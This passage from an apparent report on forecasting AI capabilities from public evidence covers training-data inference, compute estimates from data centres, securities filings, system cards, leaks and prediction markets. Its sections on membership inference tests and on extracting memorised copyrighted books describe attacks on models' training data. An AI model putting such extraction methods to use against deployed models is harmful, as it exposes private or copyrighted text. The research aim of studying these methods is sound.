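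Companies also reuse tokenizers for years. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 all share one. That tokenizer therefore can't show how OpenAI changed its data between those models. Anthropic published the tokenizer for its first two generations of Claude but not Claude 3's. A newly published tokenizer can be an early sign of a company's plans, because the company has to choose it before pretraining and may intend to use it for several models.

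### Testing for particular texts

A membership test is used to judge whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. Researchers grade these tests by the probability that a random training text ranks above a random text from outside the training set. This measure, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

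*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried six published tests on open Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The best result was an AUC of 0.513, and none of the tests did significantly better than guessing.

Earlier studies had reported much better results, partly because of a flaw in how they chose texts. One popular benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which were probably in the models' training data, with articles from 2023 or later, which could not have been. Another team showed that a program that only counted words, without using a language model, could identify 94.7% of the older articles while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. The membership tests may therefore have been detecting changes in writing and subject matter. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a partly trained model and comparing texts it had already been trained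 on with texts that came later in the same shuffled order.

The tests work poorly because a single text has very little effect on a large model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal weakens as models grow and are trained on each text fewer times. Tests that use more computation do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models and beat guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Their largest model had 1 billion parameters, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the work at the scale of a leading commercial model.

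Testing a whole collection at once is more promising. If training texts scored 0.05 standard deviations higher than other texts on average, the difference would be too small to judge one document, but the averages of 10,000 training texts and 10,000 others would differ by about 3.5 times the expected random error. The outsider would still need 10,000 comparable texts that the company had certainly not used. If those texts were newer or covered different subjects, the test would again detect differences in date or subject rather than whether the texts were used in training.

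Membership tests also work much better on the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). But a forecaster needs a candidate text to test, and outsiders do not have access to a company's private reinforcement learning tasks. Even a reliable positive result would show only that the company had used a text, not how large a share of the training such texts made up.

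One test of what a model was trained on works through an ordinary interface. It relies on the fact that a model can learn what a rare token means only by seeing it in training. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used the gpt-oss models' parameters to pick out 50 strange Chinese tokens, then asked GPT-5 to translate them. GPT-5 understood several, including a phrase from adult websites, so its training data almost certainly contained them. This is better evidence of how OpenAI filters its data than of what GPT-5 can do, and the method works only for strings that are tokens.

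### Memorised passages and cut-off dates

Models sometimes repeat long passages from their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models, although most of their experiments yielded no more than 10% of a book. The open-weight models Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

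A memorised passage doesn't prove that the company used the whole book, because the model may have learned a famous page from quotations online. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) warns that even an exact match doesn't prove that the model was trained on the text. A model may also have been trained on a book it doesn't reproduce. Memorisation is more useful as evidence in a copyright case than in a forecast of capabilities, because a forecast depends on the proportions of the whole training mixture.

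Cut-off dates are easier to estimate. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance. They had another model grade the answers, then used a statistical program to look for dates after which the average grade dropped sharply. The procedure needs only a model's ordinary interface, so it also works on closed models.

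| Model | Cut-off stated by the company | Dates of sharp drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cut-off date is much less reliable. Grok 4's answer was a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b's was September 2021.

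Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may reflect an older collection of text followed by a smaller update. That would help show how Anthropic builds its datasets, but the timing casts doubt on it. The first drop falls in the same two weeks of February 2023 for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Mistral Medium 3, and four companies are unlikely to have finished their main collections at the same time by chance. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may share a source that covers later events less fully. *Dated Data* (2024) found a problem of this kind in Common Crawl, whose newer archives still contain many old pages.

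The final drop is more useful, especially when a forecaster compares several models from one company. For three DeepSeek models from 2025 (V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1), it occurs on 1, 15 and 22 July 2024. This suggests that the models share much of their pretraining data and that DeepSeek improved them mainly in later stages of training. If the final drop occurs a year later in a newer model, a forecaster can infer that the company has added newer text, but not what kind or how much.

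### How far does the last model's data predict the next one's?

Companies have good reasons to reuse much of their data, and the software that prepares it, from one model to the next. Software for collecting and filtering text takes a lot of work to build, and old web pages and books remain useful. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI extended GPT-4o's tokenizer and reused GPT-4o's filters for material about dangerous weapons. Post-training also has some continuity, since a company can go back to the same suppliers for its reinforcement learning environments.

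Barbero and colleagues point out that if a model repeats parts of its training data, a second model trained on its output is partly learning from the original data. OpenAI used earlier GPT models to generate synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so some of what those models learned probably passed to it this way.

The data mix can change sharply from one generation of models to the next. The estimated share of code in the tokenizer's training data rose from under 1% for GPT-2, whose tokenizer OpenAI reused for GPT-3, to 63% for GPT-3.5. The exact figures may not apply to the models' own training data, but OpenAI did start training the GPT-3.5 family on large amounts of code. If an outsider had correctly worked out GPT-3's data mix and assumed the next generation would use the same one, they would have expected too little improvement in programming. The estimated share of non-English text made a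 similar jump with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Models that one company releases at about the same time may still have quite different training data. The blogger Goedecke guesses that OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on heavily filtered or synthetic text, as Microsoft did with its Phi models. Goedecke bases this partly on a leading Phi researcher's move to OpenAI, which is weak evidence. If the guess is right, the gpt-oss models are a poor guide to GPT-5's data, despite the shared tokenizer. They are the only recent OpenAI models that outsiders can sample freely.

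Post-training data can change fastest, because a company can buy or build thousands of new tasks between releases. Outsiders can see little of this change in a closed model. Barbero and colleagues report that developers increasingly include material aimed at particular skills, such as mathematics and reasoning, in earlier stages of training, so the data for those stages may now change in this way too.

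No study has measured how much a leading company's mix of training data changes from one model to the next, because that would require the true figures for both. The broad mix of pretraining text probably stays the same when a company builds several releases on the same pretrained model, but this is less certain when it pretrains a new one. The last model is weaker evidence about the next model's reinforcement learning tasks than about its pretraining text.

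Even a perfect estimate of the training data for a company's latest model might only slightly improve a forecast of its next model's scores. Forecasters can extrapolate from the company's past scores, which already reflect the data used. The estimate is more useful when it can be compared with one for an earlier model, because a change in the data may explain an unusual gain.

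## Which public sources can a forecaster still use?

Released models are evidence of what a company has already done, so an outside forecaster who wants to learn what it is preparing has to use other records, such as building permits, securities filings, court rulings and job advertisements. Some of these appear years before a model and others only on the day of its release, and the earliest usually reveal the least about what the model will be able to do.

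### Computing power

Data centres give the longest warning because they take a long time to build and anyone with satellite images can watch the work. The time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt (2026). In November 2025, Epoch AI launched the Frontier Data Centers Hub, an open database of the largest sites.

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements and social media posts, then examines satellite images and any available permits. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment around a building indicates how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI uses that power and the likely types of chip to estimate the site's computing capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth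 with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough on their own.

The entry for one site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, shows what these estimates look like.

| | September 2026 | Third quarter of 2028 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 237 megawatts | 395 megawatts |
| Computing power | 199,000 H100-equivalents | 904,000 H100-equivalents |
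| Capital cost | $9.0 billion | $15.0 billion |

The site's electrical power would grow 1.7-fold but its computing power 4.5-fold, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. A forecaster who counted only megawatts would miss most of the increase. The cost comes to about $38 million per megawatt in both columns. Epoch AI probably calculated it from the electrical power, so it is not separate evidence of the site's size.

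These figures put a rough ceiling on a training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. If Google devoted the whole Omaha site to one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the training compute would be

$$199{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times 10^{6} \approx 6\times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

By the same calculation, the 2028 site could reach about 2.8 × 10²⁷. But Google also needs chips to run experiments and answer customers' requests, and Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the site "speculative". If only a tenth of the chips went to the run, the current figure would fall to 6 × 10²⁵. Google could also combine several sites, which would raise the figure. Epoch AI's dates are the earliest by which it expects a site to have reached each milestone, so a forecaster should allow for delays.

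Forecasters can rarely use records of chip purchases to work out how much computing power one developer has. Nvidia told investors that two customers accounted for 39% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025, but it named neither. Many of its direct customers assemble or resell equipment, and cloud companies rent their chips to several AI developers at once. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, and its analyst had no "great estimate" for any of the five largest. Total chip sales can therefore rise quickly while one developer's share barely changes.

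Compute estimates for released models also need care. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it inferred this figure from the model's benchmark scores and marked it as low-precision. Using such an estimate to predict scores is circular, because unusually good training data would raise both the scores and the compute estimate.

Projections of the number of large models have a different gap. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its records trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The count includes only announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so it would omit an internal model of any size.

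GPT-5 is the best-known case in which extrapolating the compute trend led to a wrong forecast. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT had been about a hundred times as large as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the more capable model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI found post-training a better use of its time and did not want to wait for a larger run because of competition.

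Forecasters could not have predicted this choice from OpenAI's total spending on research computing. That spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI could not separate training from research within the total. The increase might have led forecasters to expect a much larger model, and even if they had known the model's size, they might have expected it to be less capable than it was.

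### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its finances, plans and risks. It can face legal action over misleading statements, so its figures are usually more reliable than a remark in an interview. But it also has a reason to list everything that might go wrong, which makes a real warning hard to tell from a routine one.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October and was amended twice in November, gave outsiders new information about the company's access to chips. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted just over $180 billion of computing commitments in Anthropic's own announcements. The first amendment put total commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term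 compute* (2026). The announcements had covered about a fifth of that total, although Anthropic may have signed some of the contracts after AllMind's count.

Readers of Anthropic's S-1 arrived at different totals for the company's commitments. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reported more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years in the October version, including $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. The two sources presumably counted different kinds of contract. A week later, the Google figure had risen to $121.3 billion.

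These sums are hard to turn into a forecast for the next model. The commitments run for up to two decades and average perhaps $45 billion a year, but the spending may be uneven. A dollar spent later will also buy more computing. By Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, the cost per H100-equivalent falls from about $45,000 now to $17,000 in 2028.

The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter is a smaller number, but it may be more useful for near-term forecasts. Such contracts cost Anthropic significantly more than long-term ones, so it probably wouldn't have used them unless it needed more chips than it had arranged in advance. The chips may not have been for training, though. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in the same quarter, so customers' use of Claude probably took up many of them.

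Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A forecaster can learn from the plan where the company intends to direct its effort, but the company may not succeed.

### The threshold in Anthropic's filing

For a forecaster, the most informative part of the filing was a paragraph that Anthropic rewrote twice in 15 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, and removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as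 exceeding that threshold.

The 2 November wording came three days before METR published its assessment and eight days before the formal determination. An outsider who read only the first version would have had no reason to treat the warning as more than standard caution. Comparing versions is a good way to find the sentences a company has had to think about, because lawyers have little reason to change routine text.

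The filing, however, did not give useful advance notice of a model's abilities. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it based its determination on, how much acceleration it expects or when. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the second amendment, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That judgment and the filing's determination can both be true, because the determination concerns the company's direction rather than a single model.

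A forecaster can still use the definition in Anthropic's policy, which describes a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. If the ordinary rate were the 15.5 points per year seen earlier on Anthropic's capability index, a doubling would mean 31 points per year. This is a rough guide to what the company expects at some point, but Anthropic did not say when, so a forecaster who uses it to predict next quarter's progress is assuming a date. The policy's baseline may also differ from 15.5.

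Forecasters who wait for firmer evidence also risk recognizing faster progress late. Anthropic acknowledges that much of its data comes from "lagging indicators". Better scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished.

### Deals, court records and hiring

The data summaries that companies file in the EU and California are too vague to show a change of priorities, so forecasters look for evidence in records kept by others. Companies that sell data sometimes have to disclose information that the buyers keep private. When Reddit prepared to list its shares in February 2024, it told investors that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million, with terms of two to three years. The disclosure confirmed that AI companies would pay for ordinary people's conversations, but it did not show how heavily any of them would weight Reddit's posts in training.

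Licences can also mislead forecasters about their purpose. A publisher's deal may settle a copyright dispute or let a chatbot quote the day's news, with little effect on the training data. Acquisitions can mislead in the same way. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript programs. The purchase fitted Anthropic's focus on coding, which was already well known, and may have had more to do with its coding product than with training the next model.

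Lawsuits provide more detail, but it arrives late. In June 2025, a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic said that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Anthropic had hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project in February 2024 to lead this work. The public learned about the effort some 16 months after he was hired, too late to help predict the capabilities of Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7 and 4, which Anthropic had already released.

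Court documents are also incomplete. Authors sue over books, so their lawyers have no reason to ask about synthetic mathematics problems or the reinforcement learning tasks a company builds for itself. A forecaster who relied on these documents would overestimate the importance of the material that people sue over.

Recruitment tends to come earlier and can reveal something about post-training. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models to build financial models. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and said it averaged 68.4% on an in-house test of junior bankers' spreadsheet work, up from 59.1% for GPT-5.1. A forecaster who raised their forecast for financial work after reading the Bloomberg report would have been right.

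But a forecaster could not have predicted a nine-point rise from the report, and OpenAI chose the test. The bankers' work may even have gone mainly into a later model, and GPT-5.2's gain may have come from general improvement. Job advertisements are weaker evidence than reports of people already at work, because companies don't fill every post and may want an expert to sell a product or test its safety. Contractors often work through suppliers that don't name their clients, and some companies build their training environments in-house, so there is no contract for outsiders to find.

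Forecasters can learn about a training method from published research before it is used in a major model. In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, in a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Eleven months later, it released DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. A careful reader could have guessed that DeepSeek would apply the method to a larger model, but it would have been much harder to guess how well that would work. Many published methods are also never used in a product, and the leading American companies have good reason to keep their most valuable ideas unpublished.

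### System cards and SB 53

A system card is usually published too late to help predict the capabilities of the model it describes, but it can contain a warning about the next one. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to gain this ability soon. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as reaching its "high" level for biological risk.

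Anthropic gave a similar warning in the same week of February. It said there was a substantial probability that the model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic applied these safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Its warning gave the public about three months' notice and the other gave about five, and both were correct.

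These warnings worked partly because each company had tested its models against a fixed threshold and could see that the results were getting close. Few skills have such a threshold, so nobody publishes a warning that the next model is likely to be much better at tax law, for example. Companies also control the wording. METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found the public one much less informative.

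California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made part of this reporting compulsory. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used in post-training. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, and explain any important change within 30 days.

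A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model of this size. For large developers, the report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law allows publication on the day of release, so forecasters may get no advance notice. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed.

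The reports that would help forecasters most are not public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries could cover a powerful internal model long before its release, but the law exempts them from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office is to publish a yearly report of combined, anonymised information about serious safety incidents. The report may show that something went wrong at one of the companies without identifying the model.

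### Early tests and open models

Outside evaluators often know a model's abilities before the public does, but they may not be free to publish. METR published its observations on Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks after making them. Anonymous testing can give everyone an early look at a model. Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, lets companies test models under code names. In May 2024, users noticed a strong model there about a week before OpenAI announced GPT-4o. An OpenAI researcher then confirmed that it was a version of GPT-4o.

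A week is short, and users could not be sure who had made the model until OpenAI told them. Companies can also test several versions and release only one, so an impressive anonymous model may never go on sale.

Open-weight models are more useful for learning what a method can do. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders can work out this figure for few closed models. In its later report on R1, DeepSeek said that reinforcement learning had raised the score of a version of V3 on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months earlier without explaining how it trained the model.

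This report showed outside forecasters that automatic checking of answers was enough to produce a very large gain, so they could expect other companies to try it in 2025. The report could not show how far the gain would carry over to tasks that are harder to check, or how much more a company could gain if it had already done this kind of training. The best open-weight models are usually some months behind the leading closed ones, so the reports on them may describe methods that the leading companies have already replaced.

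### Leaks and staff statements

A leak gave advance notice of Claude Mythos. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The company confirmed that it was testing a new model with some customers and called it "a step change" in performance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 12 days later.

Anthropic confirmed this leak, which made it much better evidence than most leaks. The copies that then circulated online were less certain evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the same post, identical except that the model is named Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anthropic said they were early drafts.

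The leaked drafts were right that the new model was stronger, but they were advertising copy. They promised "dramatically higher scores" than any previous model, and forecasters still disagreed months later about whether Mythos Preview was far above the trend or roughly on it. Someone who had read the leak should have raised the probability that a stronger model was coming soon, but had much less reason to change their estimate of the trend.

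Employees' statements can give earlier clues. In July 2023, Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that he would try to generalize the methods that let such programs think for longer before a move, and that the result might be slower and more expensive but far more capable. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

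This looks like an excellent forecast in hindsight, but people remember the posts that came true. Many researchers join companies with ambitious plans, and most of those plans don't become products. Company leaders' predictions also have a mixed record. A statement about work already under way deserves more weight than one about what AI will do to the world.

### What prediction markets measure

Prediction markets offer a probability that changes daily, but it applies only to the question in the contract and doesn't summarise the other evidence. On 24 November 2026, traders on Polymarket gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the "best AI model" at the end of the month, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). The contract's outcome depended on Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, and not on coding tests, long tasks or scientific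 ability.

Because so many people vote, a trader can be almost certain which company will finish first even when the difference between the models is tiny. A high probability therefore doesn't imply a large lead. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,539 on that leaderboard, and its next-best model, Argon, scored 1,528. If these scores work like the chess ratings described earlier, users would prefer Carbon to Argon in about 52% of comparisons.

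Unannounced models are a problem for these markets too. Polymarket's contracts name companies, while those on Kalshi, a rival platform, name individual models. In July and September 2026, Anthropic won on Polymarket, but every model listed on Kalshi lost. Presumably an Anthropic model that Kalshi had not listed came first, so traders there could not have bet on it.

Markets can also put a high probability on a date that turns out to be wrong. AllMind reports that on 6 September, Polymarket gave an 88.5% probability to Anthropic listing its shares by 31 October. On 5 November, the company was still planning to list later that month (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One miss doesn't show that the price was unreasonable, since an event with that probability should fail to happen about one time in nine.

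### Trading by insiders

Some prediction market traders already know the outcome they are betting on. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information in these markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not disclose which trades were involved. The same report described 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts, including some on the release date of GPT-5.

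In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious, but the traders may have guessed well or followed a rumour.

In the best-documented case, which doesn't concern an AI model, prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, in May 2026 with using confidential data to bet on Google-related questions, such as who would be the most searched person of 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million between October and December and made about $1.2 million. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

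According to the complaint in that case, Spagnuolo bet on the musician d4vd when market prices implied that d4vd had almost no chance of coming first (Fortune, 2026). If the allegation is true, the price was almost as wrong as it could be even while someone with access to the answer was buying. A low price for a model release is therefore weak evidence that no release is imminent. Insiders may not have started trading, or may keep their bets small to avoid detection.

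A sudden rise in a prediction market's odds with no public news deserves more attention. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that bets on unlikely outcomes won 52% of the time in Polymarket's military markets. Such bets should win far less often if nobody has private information. No comparable figure exists for AI markets, and traders who know about this pattern may copy any large bet, even if the person who placed it was guessing.

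Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction platforms have courted people with inside knowledge, arguing that their bets provide a useful "signal". Dismissals and prosecutions of insiders will probably weaken that signal. It mostly concerns release dates and names anyway, because those are what the contracts cover. An employee who knows when a model will be released can profit from that without revealing anything about the model's capabilities.

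Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a leak moves a prediction market's price from 30% to 70%, the new price already includes the leak, so raising the forecast again because of the leak would count it twice.

### The sources compared

The lead times below come mainly from the cases in this section, so other cases may differ widely.

| Source | What it shows | Lead time | Main bias |
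|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre images and permits | Upper limit on computing power | About 1 to 3.6 years | User and purpose often unknown |
| Compute estimates for released models | Scale of past training | None for that model | Some derived from test scores |
| Securities filings | Spending, plans, self-assessments | Days to years | Routine warnings and promotion |
| Licensing deals and acquisitions | Broad interests | Months | May have little to do with training |
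| Court records | Particular datasets | Usually after release | Only disputed material |
| Hiring and contractors | Skills in training | Weeks to months | May serve other products |
| Published research | Methods | About a year | Companies choose what to reveal |
| System cards and risk reports | Current skills, some warnings | 3 to 5 months for warnings | Developer controls the wording |
| SB 53 public reports | Risk assessments | None guaranteed | Internal-use summaries stay confidential |
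| Early outside tests | Measured ability | Days to weeks | Publication delays |
| Open-weight technical reports | Results of known methods | Months, for other companies' models | Models trail the leaders |
| Leaks and staff statements | Existence and direction | Days to about a year | Promotion; failures forgotten |
| Prediction markets | Release dates and rankings | Days to months | Narrow settlement rules |

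## How can a forecast allow for unknown training data?

Forecasters can partly make up for not knowing the training data by predicting from public facts, such as a model's scores on other tests or its release date. These predictions are less reliable when a company changes how it trains its models. To allow for that, forecasters can list the changes that might be under way, give each a probability, and make a separate forecast for each.

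### Predicting one test score from others

Models that do well on exam questions usually do well on maths and programming too. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Someone who knows several of a model's scores can therefore make a fair guess at another.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this into a method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for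 nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%, so three numbers could replace a model's eight scores with little loss of information.

If $S_m$ stands for these three numbers for model $m$, its predicted score on some other test is

$$Y_m \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha)}}$$

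Here $\beta$ describes how much the test draws on each ability and $\alpha$ how easy it is. The forecaster estimates both from models that have already taken the test. Training data come in only through a second equation, which explains where the abilities come from:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$C_m$ is the training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute, through better data or other means. An outsider who can test a model can measure $S_m$ directly without this equation, so the method works even for closed models such as GPT-4.

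To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Its predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute, even on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, again with good results. On two collections of agent tasks, they could predict GPT-4's score from models that scored more than 10 points lower, but that test used very few held-out models.

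The method assumes that a new model has the usual pattern of abilities, but a company's priorities can change that pattern. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the relationship between two benchmarks can change.

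Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker common factor than Ruan and colleagues did. On benchmarks created since 2023, the first component accounted for about half of the variation, compared with 80% in Ruan and colleagues' analysis. The second component favoured agent tasks over vision and very hard mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The two analyses covered different models and tests, so the drop in the first component's share may not reflect a real change.

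### From release date to test score

Nobody outside the company can test a model before it exists, so a forecast of the next model has to start from something else. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods that start from either training compute or the release date. Two of them predict the test score directly. The other four first predict a general rating, which is either the first principal component or the model's rating from users' votes on Arena. Starting from the date, the calculation is

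$$\text{rating} = a \times \text{date} + b, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k \times \text{rating} + h)}}$$

The team fitted each method to older models and used it to predict newer models' scores, across 38 models and six benchmarks in all. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| General rating used | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
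|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate forecasting methods both start from a model's release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date stands in for growth in compute and improvements in AI methods. It would stand in for better training data in the same way. The ranking of the forecasting methods is uncertain, though, because there were few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months.

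The actual forecasts used the release date and the Arena rating, which are public for almost every leading model, whereas compute often isn't. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found compute estimates for only eight of the 27 closed models in its sample, and none of those eight was released in 2026.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple and elaborate agent software because the choice of software made a large difference to scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple tools and 62.2% with the best public software.

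| Forecast | Simple software | Best public software | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 76.8% (simple), 80.9% (best) |
| Cybench, January 2026 | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13, on five of seven problems |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 | 97% by September 2026 (simple), 93.9% by April 2026 (best) |

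The best scores for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. For simple software, gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports a leaderboard on which every model uses the same basic tools. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the September score, and insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the April figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

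With the best software, the January forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had made almost the same forecasts without a formula. The forecast for simple software was much worse. By February it was 23 points too low, and a model passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. Almost all the models behind their forecasts had improved mainly through pretraining, and they expected that reasoning models could progress faster. They had also forecast a 33-point gap between scores with simple and elaborate software, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with simple tools and 80.9% in its best published result, a gap of only 4 points. Perhaps companies had by then trained their models to do the planning and checking that elaborate software used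 to do. Forecasters could not have predicted such a change from a release date and an Arena rating.

Their stated uncertainty was more realistic than their central forecasts. Their 95% interval for when an agent would match human experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An agent did so in late 2025, within the interval, but a range of almost eight years is of limited use.

### Should a forecaster extend the trend?

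The main advantage of extending a trend is that the forecaster doesn't have to know what caused it. Past improvements to companies' training data have already contributed to the slope. If companies keep finding improvements at about the same rate, the forecast will be right even if the forecaster never learns what they were.

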